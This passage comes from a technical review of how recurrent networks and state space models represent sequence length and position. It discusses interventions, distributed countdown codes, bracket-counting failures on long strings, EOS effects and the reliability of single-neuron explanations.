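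The same GRUs reached 99.1% with a general linear map, under which the count need not be perpendicular to other quantities. But the two-count program then fits nearly as well, because the single count is the number of items minus the number of responses, and a linear map can build one program's variables from the other's. These results show that researchers can control the count through the state, but they don't settle whether the network keeps one count or two.

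A match found with a more flexible map would be even weaker evidence. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They got perfect swaps on a grammatical task from language models with random weights. Linear maps do not have this problem. For example, even a linear map raised the score of the program that Grant and colleagues wrote for the unusual GRUs to only 89.4% in those GRUs and 72.2% in a GRU trained on three kinds of item.

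The swapped part was also large, at 16 or 64 coordinates, whichever worked better, which is up to half of a 128-unit GRU. When Grant and colleagues allowed the linear map only one coordinate, the single count still moved correctly in 94.4% of trials in GRUs trained on three kinds of item, and in 92.4% in the LSTMs. One number is therefore nearly enough to hold the count in these networks, as researchers assume when they scan for a length unit, but that number need not be the value of any single unit.

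The count was not perfectly discrete either. In the GRUs, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Both the networks and the learned maps were trained on more small counts than large ones, which may partly explain this.

### Positions stored by size

A network that must repeat a list has to store which token came at which position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. In the smallest networks, they found that all the positions share the same directions and differ in scale, although they had expected a separate part of the state for each position.

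Their toy version of this code adds up the symbols' vectors with shrinking weights:

$$h = x_1 + \gamma x_2 + \gamma^2 x_3 + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

The first symbol has weight 1 and the others' weights total less than 0.67, so the first dominates. The network outputs it, receives it back as input, and subtracts it. The second symbol then dominates, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The representation requires the output to be fed back, and GRUs that did not receive their own output stored the symbols differently.

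To test the idea, they changed one stored symbol by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the symbol's position. They compared this with swapping the part of the state assigned to one position or to pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered list perfectly.

| Units | Swap one position's part | Swap parts for neighbouring pairs | Scaled change |
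|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 64 units, a linear classifier on the final state recovered 1% of the lists in full, and a classifier with a hidden layer recovered 4%. A decoder that removed the symbols one at a time recovered 97%. A researcher who tried only the standard classifiers would conclude that the state had lost the order of the symbols.

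This result concerns where the network stores each symbol, not how many it has read. In the 64-unit GRU, the update gates closed gradually and together as the list went on. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current symbol and the old state. The symbols were random, so some weighted sum of the old state must have changed steadily with the number of symbols read. A scan for that number might well succeed in this network, even though no direction in its state is reserved for the third symbol.

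In the largest GRU, by contrast, the gates closed sharply. Different units closed at different positions, so each group of units kept the symbols from its own part of the list. Individual units were therefore linked to position, but their values encoded the symbol, not the count. The scaled change also worked on this network, at 94%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decay rates across units can approximate the sharp closing well enough for this to happen. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that the network uses the code on which the intervention was based.

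*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same code in an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. Later sounds again changed the state less than earlier ones. But the direction for a given sound also rotated with its position, and its directions at distant positions were almost at right angles. The researchers then changed the state to replace one sound, turning a real word into a made-up one. A change scaled and rotated for the position worked in 72.3% of cases, compared with 63.1% for the original scaled change. Swapping a separate part of the state for each position never worked.

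### A countdown shared by many units

Copying tasks can also show how a network decides when to stop. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained tanh networks and linear state space models, each with 128 units, to read eight symbols and an instruction, copy the symbols two, three or four times, and then emit EOS. Each design was trained with five seeds. After the instruction, the networks received only zeros as input, not their own output, so the state had to encode the time until EOS.

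This task separates remaining length from generated length. For example, a run with an instruction for four copies has 16 symbols left after finishing two, as does a run with an instruction for two copies that is about to start, but the first has already written 16 symbols and the second none. In the tanh networks, states with the same remaining length and the same stored symbols were close together, and their average distance was 16.5% of the distance between states one copy apart.

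Dräger subtracted the average state for each output symbol and kept the two directions of greatest variance. A linear fit using these two components predicted the remaining steps on new sequences with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the seed. If the three instructions are equally common, an R² of 0.73 corresponds to a typical error of about 4.3 steps, and 0.98 to about 1.2 steps. In every network, the fit was better than those from all 32 random pairs of directions. Since the networks stopped at exactly the right step on every test sequence, they must have used more information than this linear fit captured.

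Dräger then fitted a transformation of the whole state, $T(h)$, meant to turn a state with $n$ copies left into one with $n - 1$ left. On held-out sequences, he applied it between copies and let the network continue.

| Change to the state | Stopped at the intended step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted change | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average shift for that count and copy | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
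| Change fitted to mismatched sequences | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| State replaced by the average target state | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

This is close to the shift test described for single units, but it shifts the count by eight tokens and changes the whole state instead of one coordinate. The average shift is the same for all stored sequences at a given stage, yet it gave a fully correct output in 72.8% of cases, so most of the change does not depend on the content. The fitted change did better because it could adjust to the stored symbols, which also means it doesn't isolate the count as a separate part of the state.

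The individual units still matter. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the states of two runs with the same symbols but different instructions, then

$$\Delta_{t+1} = D_{t+1} W_h \Delta_t$$

The recurrent weights $W_h$ mix the difference across units, and the diagonal matrix $D$ shrinks it in each unit by an amount that depends on how flat tanh is at that unit's input. Dräger calculated that shuffling the entries of $D$ among the units would leave 1.0% of the outputs correct, so the units are not interchangeable even though the signal is spread over many of them. Replacing each entry with its unit's average value for that step would leave 85.9% correct.

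Because every sequence had eight symbols, the experiment cannot show whether the network counts down the remaining symbols or separately tracks the copies left and the position within a copy. The shared countdown was also less reliable in a second group of networks, which Dräger trained on one to six copies. Four of these networks learned the task. Two showed the same organisation, while the other two had states that still depended substantially on the original instruction at high counts.

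### A count in the angle of two units

In the linear state space models, the state consists of 64 pairs of units. At each step, the network turns each pair by a fixed angle and multiplies it by a fixed factor. To see why this makes a count hard to find, take a single pair that starts at $(1, 0)$ and turns by 150° per token without changing its length:

$$x_t = \cos(150° \cdot t), \qquad y_t = \sin(150° \cdot t)$$

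| Tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $x$ | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 |
| Unit $y$ | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each count from 1 to 12 has its own pair of values, so the pair encodes the count exactly. For example, $x$ is 0.87 after both five and seven tokens, but $y$ is 0.5 after five and −0.5 after seven. Yet the R² with the count is 0.04 for $x$ and 0.003 for $y$, and a regression on both reaches only 0.05. Unlike in the earlier mixture of $n$ and $m$, no fixed change of axes would help, because the count is encoded as an angle around a circle, which a linear fit cannot recover. Grouping by position would work better, since position explains 100% of each unit's variance.

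Swapping one unit fails here too. If $x$ from the twelfth token replaces $x$ at the third, the pair becomes $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle at an angle of 45°, halfway between the angles for five and ten tokens. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same example to prove that swapping coordinates can create states that the network never produces on its own. They show that this can happen when the set of natural states has almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a unit plays no part in the count, and a successful swap can rely on pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

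The output layer can still use the angle to stop at the right time, because it needs only a signal that is highest at the right step, not one that rises steadily. In the example, $x$ peaks at the twelfth token, though it comes close at the fifth and seventh, where it is 0.87. Starting the pair at a different angle would move the peak to a different token.

### Sixty-four pairs that line up at the end

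The peak can be much clearer when many pairs turn at different speeds. Suppose there are 64 pairs, and pair $q$ adds $\cos(\omega_q (t - T))$ to the score for stopping at step $t$, where $\omega_q$ is the angle the pair turns per step and $T$ is the right time to stop. These terms add up to 64 at $T$ and mostly cancel at other times, when the total is typically around 6 in size if the speeds are widely spread.

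Dräger found a less perfect version of this in the trained state space models. He again compared runs with the same symbols but different instructions. The pairs' contributions to the score for EOS largely cancelled during copying and reinforced one another near the stopping time. Their combined effect at EOS was 2.6 to 3.6 times what unrelated contributions of the same sizes would typically give. If all 64 contributions were equal and perfectly aligned, it would be 8 times as large.

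To test whether stopping depends on this alignment, he took the difference between two such runs and rotated it by a separate random angle in each pair. The rotation changes only the timing between pairs, not the size of the difference in any pair. Only 1.5% to 4.7% of runs then stopped at the intended step, although at least 99.9% of the copied symbols were correct. In the simplified picture, random rotations remove the peak at $T$ because the 64 terms no longer reach their maximum together.

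When he rotated all the pairs by the same random angle, 26.8% to 31.6% of runs still stopped correctly. This rotation keeps the pairs aligned with one another, but rotating by an angle $\alpha$ multiplies the peak by $\cos\alpha$, which is above 0.5 for only a third of all angles. Stopping correctly therefore also depends on the direction of the combined signal.

One fixed direction was still enough to set the stopping time. For each network, Dräger fitted a vector $\xi$ and added $(r - 3)\xi$ to the first output state of a run instructed to make three copies, where $r$ was the target number of copies. For targets of 1, 2, 4 and 5, this produced exactly $r$ correct copies in 91.1% to 97.4% of runs, compared with at most 0.1% for random vectors of the same length. The fit had not used $r = 4$, and training had never included five copies, but the method failed at six copies.

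Adding $\xi$ can work even though the code rotates, because he always added it at the same step. The network then rotates the added vector along with the rest of the state, so the direction that distinguishes a long run from a short one keeps changing. A scan that pools all steps would average away much of the relation between a unit's activity and the number of copies left. Scoring units at one fixed step, across runs with different numbers of copies left, would be more likely to detect it.

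### High correlation with a small share of the count

A unit can also look more important than it is. Its share of the count, as in the shift test, depends partly on the weight the network gives it, but its R² with the count does not. If 20 units all equal the count and the network averages them, each has an R² of 1 but a share of only 5%. Copying the values of two of them from a run with a count of 13 into a run with a count of 3 would move the count only to 4. In the earlier mixture of $n$ and $m$, each unit has an R² of 0.1 but a share of 50%. A single-unit scan can therefore rank a unit with a 5% share above one with a 50% share.

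Even if a fitted direction recovers the count, the network could still have a length unit, because the direction could lie almost entirely along one unit. Grant and colleagues projected the count of their 20-unit LSTM back onto its units and found that many contributed. Dräger did not report how well the best single unit in his tanh networks predicted the remaining steps.

### Small networks and artificial tasks

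All these networks are small by current standards, and none of them generates ordinary sentences. Most of the tasks also require an exact length, which an instruction or a list of items fixes in advance. In translation, several lengths may be acceptable and a full stop also signals the end, so a model may need only a rough count, which it may represent differently.

The design of the networks also influences the results. Once the input ends, Dräger's state space models have no constant to add at each step, so they cannot use an ordinary additive counter. A pair that turned by only 1° per step could imitate one, since its sine would rise almost evenly over 32 steps, but the design clearly favours rotation. LSTMs do not have this limitation, and those that Shi and colleagues trained to copy strings and Weiss and colleagues trained on $a^nb^n$ kept the count in one unit. So a small network trained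 on an artificial task does not always spread its count over many units.

The codes seem to be easier to find in larger networks. As the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues grew, they went from storing information by scale alone to using separate parts of the state. Wider GRUs also fitted the single count of Grant and colleagues better under an orthogonal map. These results make it less likely that a translation model with 1,000 units per layer stores its count in a code like the onion. However, Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models also have far more to store, so the pressure to compress could be just as great. Neither trend implies that a larger network would store the count in a single unit.

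Limited evidence from natural language also suggests that the count is spread over many units. Momeni and colleagues trained an LSTM on real English words, and its code for position was more complicated than the one found with random symbols. However, they studied one trained network and sequences of only a few sounds. The GRU of Lee and colleagues also spread its countdown over many units, and in the translation model of Shi and colleagues, the whole layer predicted length better than unit 109 did.

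The artificial tasks show that count-like neurons can fail to carry the count, but not how often this happens in networks trained on text. The method of Grant and colleagues could help answer that question for a translation LSTM. Researchers would learn the one direction that best transfers the remaining length between sentences, then measure how much of the effect comes from each unit. If unit 109 accounted for most of it, the single-unit description would be a good one.

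## How far a single-unit explanation holds on other inputs and models

Even an accurate description of a unit is based on particular texts and one trained network. Unit 109 tracked the number of words read in one translation model, on one set of test sentences. Only a new test could show whether it would still do so on a 500-word sentence or on computer code. For longer sequences, the clearest results come from artificial languages.

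### Counters on strings longer than the training data

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained networks with a single recurrent cell on strings of one kind of bracket, such as (()()). As in Suzgun and colleagues' experiment, the network had to predict which brackets could come next after each token, so the cell had to keep count of the open ones. The training strings had 2 to 50 tokens, and a test string counted as correct only if the network predicted correctly at every token.

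| Cell | Correct, 52–100 tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Average position of first error, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | none | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | none, except 4% in one network | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | none | 473 |

LSTMs that counted almost perfectly at twice the training length failed on every string at 20 times that length. These figures are averages over ten networks per design. Many of the ReLU networks never learned the task, so El-Naggar and colleagues kept the best 10 of 30.

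To see how the counts went wrong, El-Naggar and colleagues used strings of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, so the count should return to zero at token 1,000. Most LSTMs made their first error shortly before then, which means each closing bracket lowered the count slightly more than each opening bracket raised it. Most ReLU networks failed at token 1,000, where a little of the count was left over. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because the size of each change in their count depended on its current value.

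A correlation would not reveal the LSTM's error. If a cell rises by 1 per opening bracket and falls by 1.04 per closing bracket, it reaches zero 19 tokens too early, but its R² with the number of open brackets over the whole string is still 0.998. Good performance on short strings does not reliably predict where the first error occurs either. Across LSTMs saved at different stages of training, the loss on strings of up to 50 tokens accounted for 51% of the variance in the position of the first error, and for the ReLU networks it accounted for 9%.

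How exact do the weights have to be? El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, answer this for the simplest possible counter, a single cell with no squashing function. At each step it multiplies its old value by a recurrent weight $U$, then adds $a$ for an opening bracket or $b$ for a closing one. They prove that the cell returns to zero after exactly those strings with equal numbers of both brackets, in any order, if and only if

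$$U = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a}{b} = -1$$

A few short strings are enough to show that $U = 1$ and $b = -a$. The string () must bring the cell back to zero, so $b + Ua = 0$. With $b = -Ua$, the value after (()) is $aU(U^2 - 1)$. Since $a$ cannot be zero, this vanishes only if $U$ is 0, 1 or −1. If $U = 0$, then $b = 0$ and a lone closing bracket would look balanced. If $U = -1$, the string (( would look balanced.

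When El-Naggar and colleagues trained such cells on strings of 2, 4 or 8 tokens, the weights came close to these values without reaching them, and came closer with longer training strings. One task was to decide whether a string had more opening brackets, more closing brackets, or equal numbers. Cells without a bias term, trained on 8-token strings, classified every training string correctly, but only 94.4% of 20-token strings and 85.7% of 50-token strings. For cells trained on 4-token strings, the figures were 79.5% and 67.2%. The last figure is close to the two thirds that a cell would score, if the three classes were equally common, by correctly identifying which bracket was in excess but never recognising a balanced string.

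A small leak can cause this pattern. With $b = -a$ and $U$ slightly below 1, the value after $n$ opening and $n$ closing brackets is

$$-a\,\frac{(1 - U^n)^2}{1 - U}$$

At $U = 0.99$, the error is 0.16 of a step for an 8-token string, small enough to be mistaken for zero, but it grows to 0.91 of a step at 20 tokens and 4.9 steps at 50. The copying network that wrote 27 letters instead of 28 had the same kind of fault, as did the LSTMs that learned $a^nb^n$ only up to some length.

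### Learning when to stop

A network that counts well can still fail on long sequences because of how it learned to stop. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of models on the same data, one with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token after every example and one without, and tested both on longer sequences. For the two tasks that require generating an output, they blocked EOS in the first model and ended both models' outputs at either the correct or the most favourable length, so neither was penalised for stopping at the wrong time.

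The table gives the LSTM results. The bracket strings have two kinds of bracket and a limit on nesting depth, and the score is how often the model strongly preferred the correct closing bracket. SCAN is a dataset of artificial commands such as "walk left twice", which the model must turn into a list of actions. The SCAN score is the share of lists that are entirely correct.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | With EOS | Without EOS |
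|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, depth up to 4 | 88–116 tokens | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| Brackets, depth up to 6 | 184–228 tokens | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| Brackets, depth up to 8 | 328–396 tokens | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |
| SCAN | up to 22 actions | longer, up to 48 | 18% | 61% |
| SCAN | up to 26 actions | longer, up to 48 | 71% | 83% |
| SCAN | up to 32 actions | longer, up to 48 | 84% | 100% |
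| German–English | up to 10 tokens | longer | 4.6 BLEU | 5.1 BLEU |
| German–English | up to 15 tokens | longer | 11.8 BLEU | 12.5 BLEU |
| German–English | up to 25 tokens | longer | 20.3 BLEU | 20.1 BLEU |

Newman and colleagues plotted the hidden states along their two directions of greatest variance. In the bracket task, the states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. In models trained with EOS, these clusters were stretched into what the researchers call length manifolds, and the state moved from one side to the other as the string went on. On strings ten times longer, the states piled up at the tips or left the clusters altogether. The researchers suspect that the network's updates break down there, but they did not change the states to test this.

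A unit aligned with the long axis of these clusters would track length very well on strings of 88 to 116 tokens, but it would also belong to the part of the state that goes wrong on longer strings. The plots can't show whether such a unit exists, because their directions mix many units.

Length was unusually useful for predicting EOS in this training data because every bracket string was long. EOS never appeared early, even at points where all the brackets were closed, so a model had to track roughly how many tokens had passed to predict it well. Ordinary sentences don't have such a sharp minimum length.

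The models trained on SCAN failed differently. Once EOS became the most likely token, the hidden state stayed in the cluster of states that go with EOS, although the test had blocked that token. The model then tended to repeat its last action or to produce unrelated ones. Newman and colleagues call this cluster a length attractor. Both versions of the model tracked position, because following "thrice" requires knowing how many actions are done, so tracking position cannot by itself explain the difference. (Transformers trained with EOS did worse on most of the SCAN splits too, though by only 5 points when training stopped at 22 actions.)

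In translation, leaving out EOS made little difference. Newman and colleagues had removed final punctuation from the training sentences, but they suspect that subtler signs of length remained. Stopping also seems to have been a minor part of the problem. The model trained with EOS on sentences of up to 10 tokens scored 26.4 on new sentences in that range and 4.6 on longer ones, even with a favourable output length, so a unit that counted perfectly on the longer sentences would have improved the translation very little.

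### The same unit on different text

The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found tracked position along lines of about 70 characters in *War and Peace*. Suppose its cell state $c$ falls from 1.5 to −1.5 over each line, or about 0.043 per character, and the newline resets it. If all the newlines were removed, a cell with a fully open forget gate would reach about −28 after 700 characters, while one with a forget gate of 0.99 would level off near −4.3. If the cell's value instead meant "a newline is due", it might settle around −1.5. The first two cells would both appear solid red in a plot coloured by $\tanh(c)$, so telling them apart requires a plot of $c$.

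Rewrapping the novel at 40 characters per line would give results that are easier to interpret than removing the newlines, because text without newlines is unlike anything that network learned from. A cell that counts characters from the last newline would cover 40/70 of its usual range before each reset. A cell that covered its whole range in 40 characters would instead be tracking the fraction of the expected line length reached so far, which the network could estimate from earlier lines.

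Position only partly explains the activity of a unit that Bau and colleagues describe in a translation encoder. The unit takes strongly negative values on numbers that open a sentence, as in the numbered paragraphs of United Nations resolutions, but does not respond strongly to numbers in mid-sentence or to other words that open a sentence. The researchers found it by plotting units that matched well across models.

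A unit that responds only to numbers at the start of a sentence will have a different position score on different documents, even though it responds to the same thing in all of them. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and the unit's activation is −1 on an opening number and 0 on every other token. If 90% of the sentences open with a number, position explains 90% of the unit's variance, and the unit would rank near the top of a list of position units. If 30% do, position explains 29%, and in a novel where 2% do, it explains 2%.

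Bau and colleagues interpret the unit as a detector for the start of list items, which may also overstate what it does. An encoder that reads only from left to right has the same state after the first token of "31. Recognizes the contribution" and "31 people attended", so at that token the unit cannot distinguish a list number from any other number that opens a sentence. Their evidence is a coloured plot of a few sentences, and they trained all of their models on UN documents. Agreement between those models shows that a position unit recurs across seeds, but not what the unit would do on other text.

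In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a Transformer. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple concept, but the concept changed when the researchers used a different dataset. They attribute this partly to each dataset covering a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They did not study recurrent networks, but that part of their explanation does not depend on attention.

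Researchers can score how well an explanation fits a neuron instead of relying on impression. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all the inputs described and on no others. An explanation can then fail through false alarms, where it predicts a response that does not occur, or misses, where the neuron responds but the explanation did not predict it. The table applies this to an invented text of 1,000 sentences, 300 of which open with a number. The text contains 1,500 numbers in all, and the unit responds to exactly the 300 that open a sentence.

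| Explanation | Tokens it covers | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a sentence | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| A number | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| The number 31 at the start of a sentence | 5 | 5 | 0 | 295 |
| Any number at the start of a sentence | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The first, second and fourth explanations all fit the unit's strongest responses perfectly. The false alarms appear only among the tokens to which the unit does not respond, so checking only the strongest responses would miss them. A counter always has some value, so for a length unit the natural equivalent check is to measure its error in tokens at each position, on text that the researcher did not use to find the unit.

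Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing the neuron has the effect the explanation implies. They applied both tests to explanations GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, another Transformer. Even the explanations rated most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. To test the list-item unit this way, one could set it to its list-item value at a mid-sentence number and check whether the translation then treats the number as a heading, for instance by adding a full stop.

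### Mamba and other current recurrent models

Recurrent language models in current use include Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM and hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention. Three studies from 2026 examine what Mamba models represent, and none reports a single unit that counts tokens. This is weak evidence that no such unit exists, because the studies did not scan for one and did not cover RWKV or xLSTM. They mostly looked for learned features or directions instead of scoring each raw coordinate.

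The closest thing to a position unit appears in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* by Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values in terms of a small number of learned features. They report a correlation of 0.65 with the token's index in the text and describe the information as spread over "subspaces" 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640.

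These five may be units under another name. The autoencoder had 230 features and a later step had 512, so number 640 cannot belong to either set, but it does fit among the 768 coordinates of the vector that the model passes between layers. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect training to put related information at every 128th coordinate. The even spacing may instead come from how the researchers sampled or stored the values. They also report only one correlation, 0.65, for all five. That is an R² of 0.42, less than half of the 0.894 that unit 109 reached, and a slow drift could easily produce it.

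Mohan and colleagues also measured how consistently groups of features behave across kinds of text. Consistency was between 0.7 and 0.8 on linguistic material and 0.45 on code. This is some reason to expect a position unit found in prose to behave differently on code, although they did not break the result down by what the features represent.

The range of input lengths is especially important for Mamba because its update multiplies the influence of an earlier token by $e^{a\Delta}$ at each step, where $a$ is negative and the step size $\Delta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. For $a = -1$, this is a forget gate between 0.90 and 0.99. Even at 0.99, a coordinate could look like a good counter on sentences but be useless over a long document, like the leaky LSTM cell described earlier. A coordinate with $a$ much closer to zero would retain earlier tokens for longer.

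A researcher who did scan Mamba would have to choose between two vectors, much as with $c$ and $h$ in an LSTM. The recurrent state carries information from token to token, while each layer updates the residual stream and passes it to the next. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) compare the two vectors in three generations of Mamba and one hybrid, Nemotron-3.5. They derived a direction in each vector for every word in the vocabulary, based on the average effect of small changes on the model's final layer, and used these directions to look for concepts that the model needs as an intermediate step.

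In Mamba-2, these concepts were easier to read from the state than from the residual stream on all six groups of tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, the state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460, on a scale from 0 to 1. In lists of 80 words, earlier words remained readable in the state even as they became less or more visible in the residual stream. The study concerns concepts, not position, but it suggests that a scan of the residual stream alone could miss information in the state. A hybrid model has a third place to search, because its attention layers store information about earlier tokens separately.

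Wang and Reid also found that readable concepts were hard to use. When they replaced one intermediate concept with another in a two-step question, the model often output the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it. A readable token count might behave similarly, so a scan of these models would also need the shift test.

Some features can appear to track position when they respond to something else. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features of a small Mamba with those of Pythia-70m, a Transformer, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. One Mamba feature activated on the "External links" heading near the end of articles. They suggest that such features reset the state and make up for Mamba's lack of built-in position information, but they did not test this. The feature would be a fair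 sign that a Wikipedia article is nearly over, but it would presumably not activate at all in a novel.

Nagaraj and colleagues also report that 99.98% of the Mamba features have a close counterpart in Pythia, which would help in carrying explanations from one design to another, but the evidence is weak. Two features could count as a close match if they were active together on as little as 35% of the tokens where either was active, and the best match reached only 41%. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would reach 35% by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues took the threshold from the data and acknowledge that they lack a chance baseline.

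*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports a countdown in Transformers that involves attention heads, which a pure Mamba model does not have. Scanning the 7-billion-parameter LSTMs and GRUs that Danieli and colleagues trained would follow more directly from the early studies. Units in those LSTMs have a ceiling, so they may count over a shorter range than unit 109 could.

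### Stating a claim with its limits

A claim that a unit tracks length should name the particular trained network, the layer and vector containing the unit, the variable it tracks, and the range of lengths and the text tested. A claim about an architecture needs results from networks trained with several seeds, and preferably on several corpora. The table shows what the best-known claims cover when stated this way.

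| Unit | Model and vector | Variable | Lengths | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-length cell | One character-level LSTM, cell state | Characters since the newline | Lines of about 70 characters | *War and Peace* |
| Unit 109 | One English–French encoder, second layer, cell state | Words read | All test sentences pooled | Translation test set |
| Neuron 77 | One 100-unit LSTM, apparently cell state | Words read | Unstated part of a 300-word sequence | Random rare words |
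| Unit 464 | One English–Spanish encoder, top layer, hidden state | Position in the sentence | All test sentences pooled | UN documents |

A score pooled over all lengths gives most weight to the common ones, so a unit can score high and still fail on the longest sentences. In Dräger's tanh networks, states with the same remaining length and the same stored symbols were close together on average. But in the worst case among the counts and positions he measured, they were 86% as far apart as states one copy apart, so the shared countdown was barely visible there. A plot of the error at each position, with the worst position marked, would show exceptions that averages hide.

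Performance just beyond the training lengths can be misleading about how far a unit's count holds. The LSTMs of El-Naggar and colleagues were still almost perfect at twice the longest training string. Testing a unit at 2, 5 and 20 times the training length would give a much better idea of where its count stops being reliable. Testing the whole network on the same inputs would show whether the unit or something else fails first.
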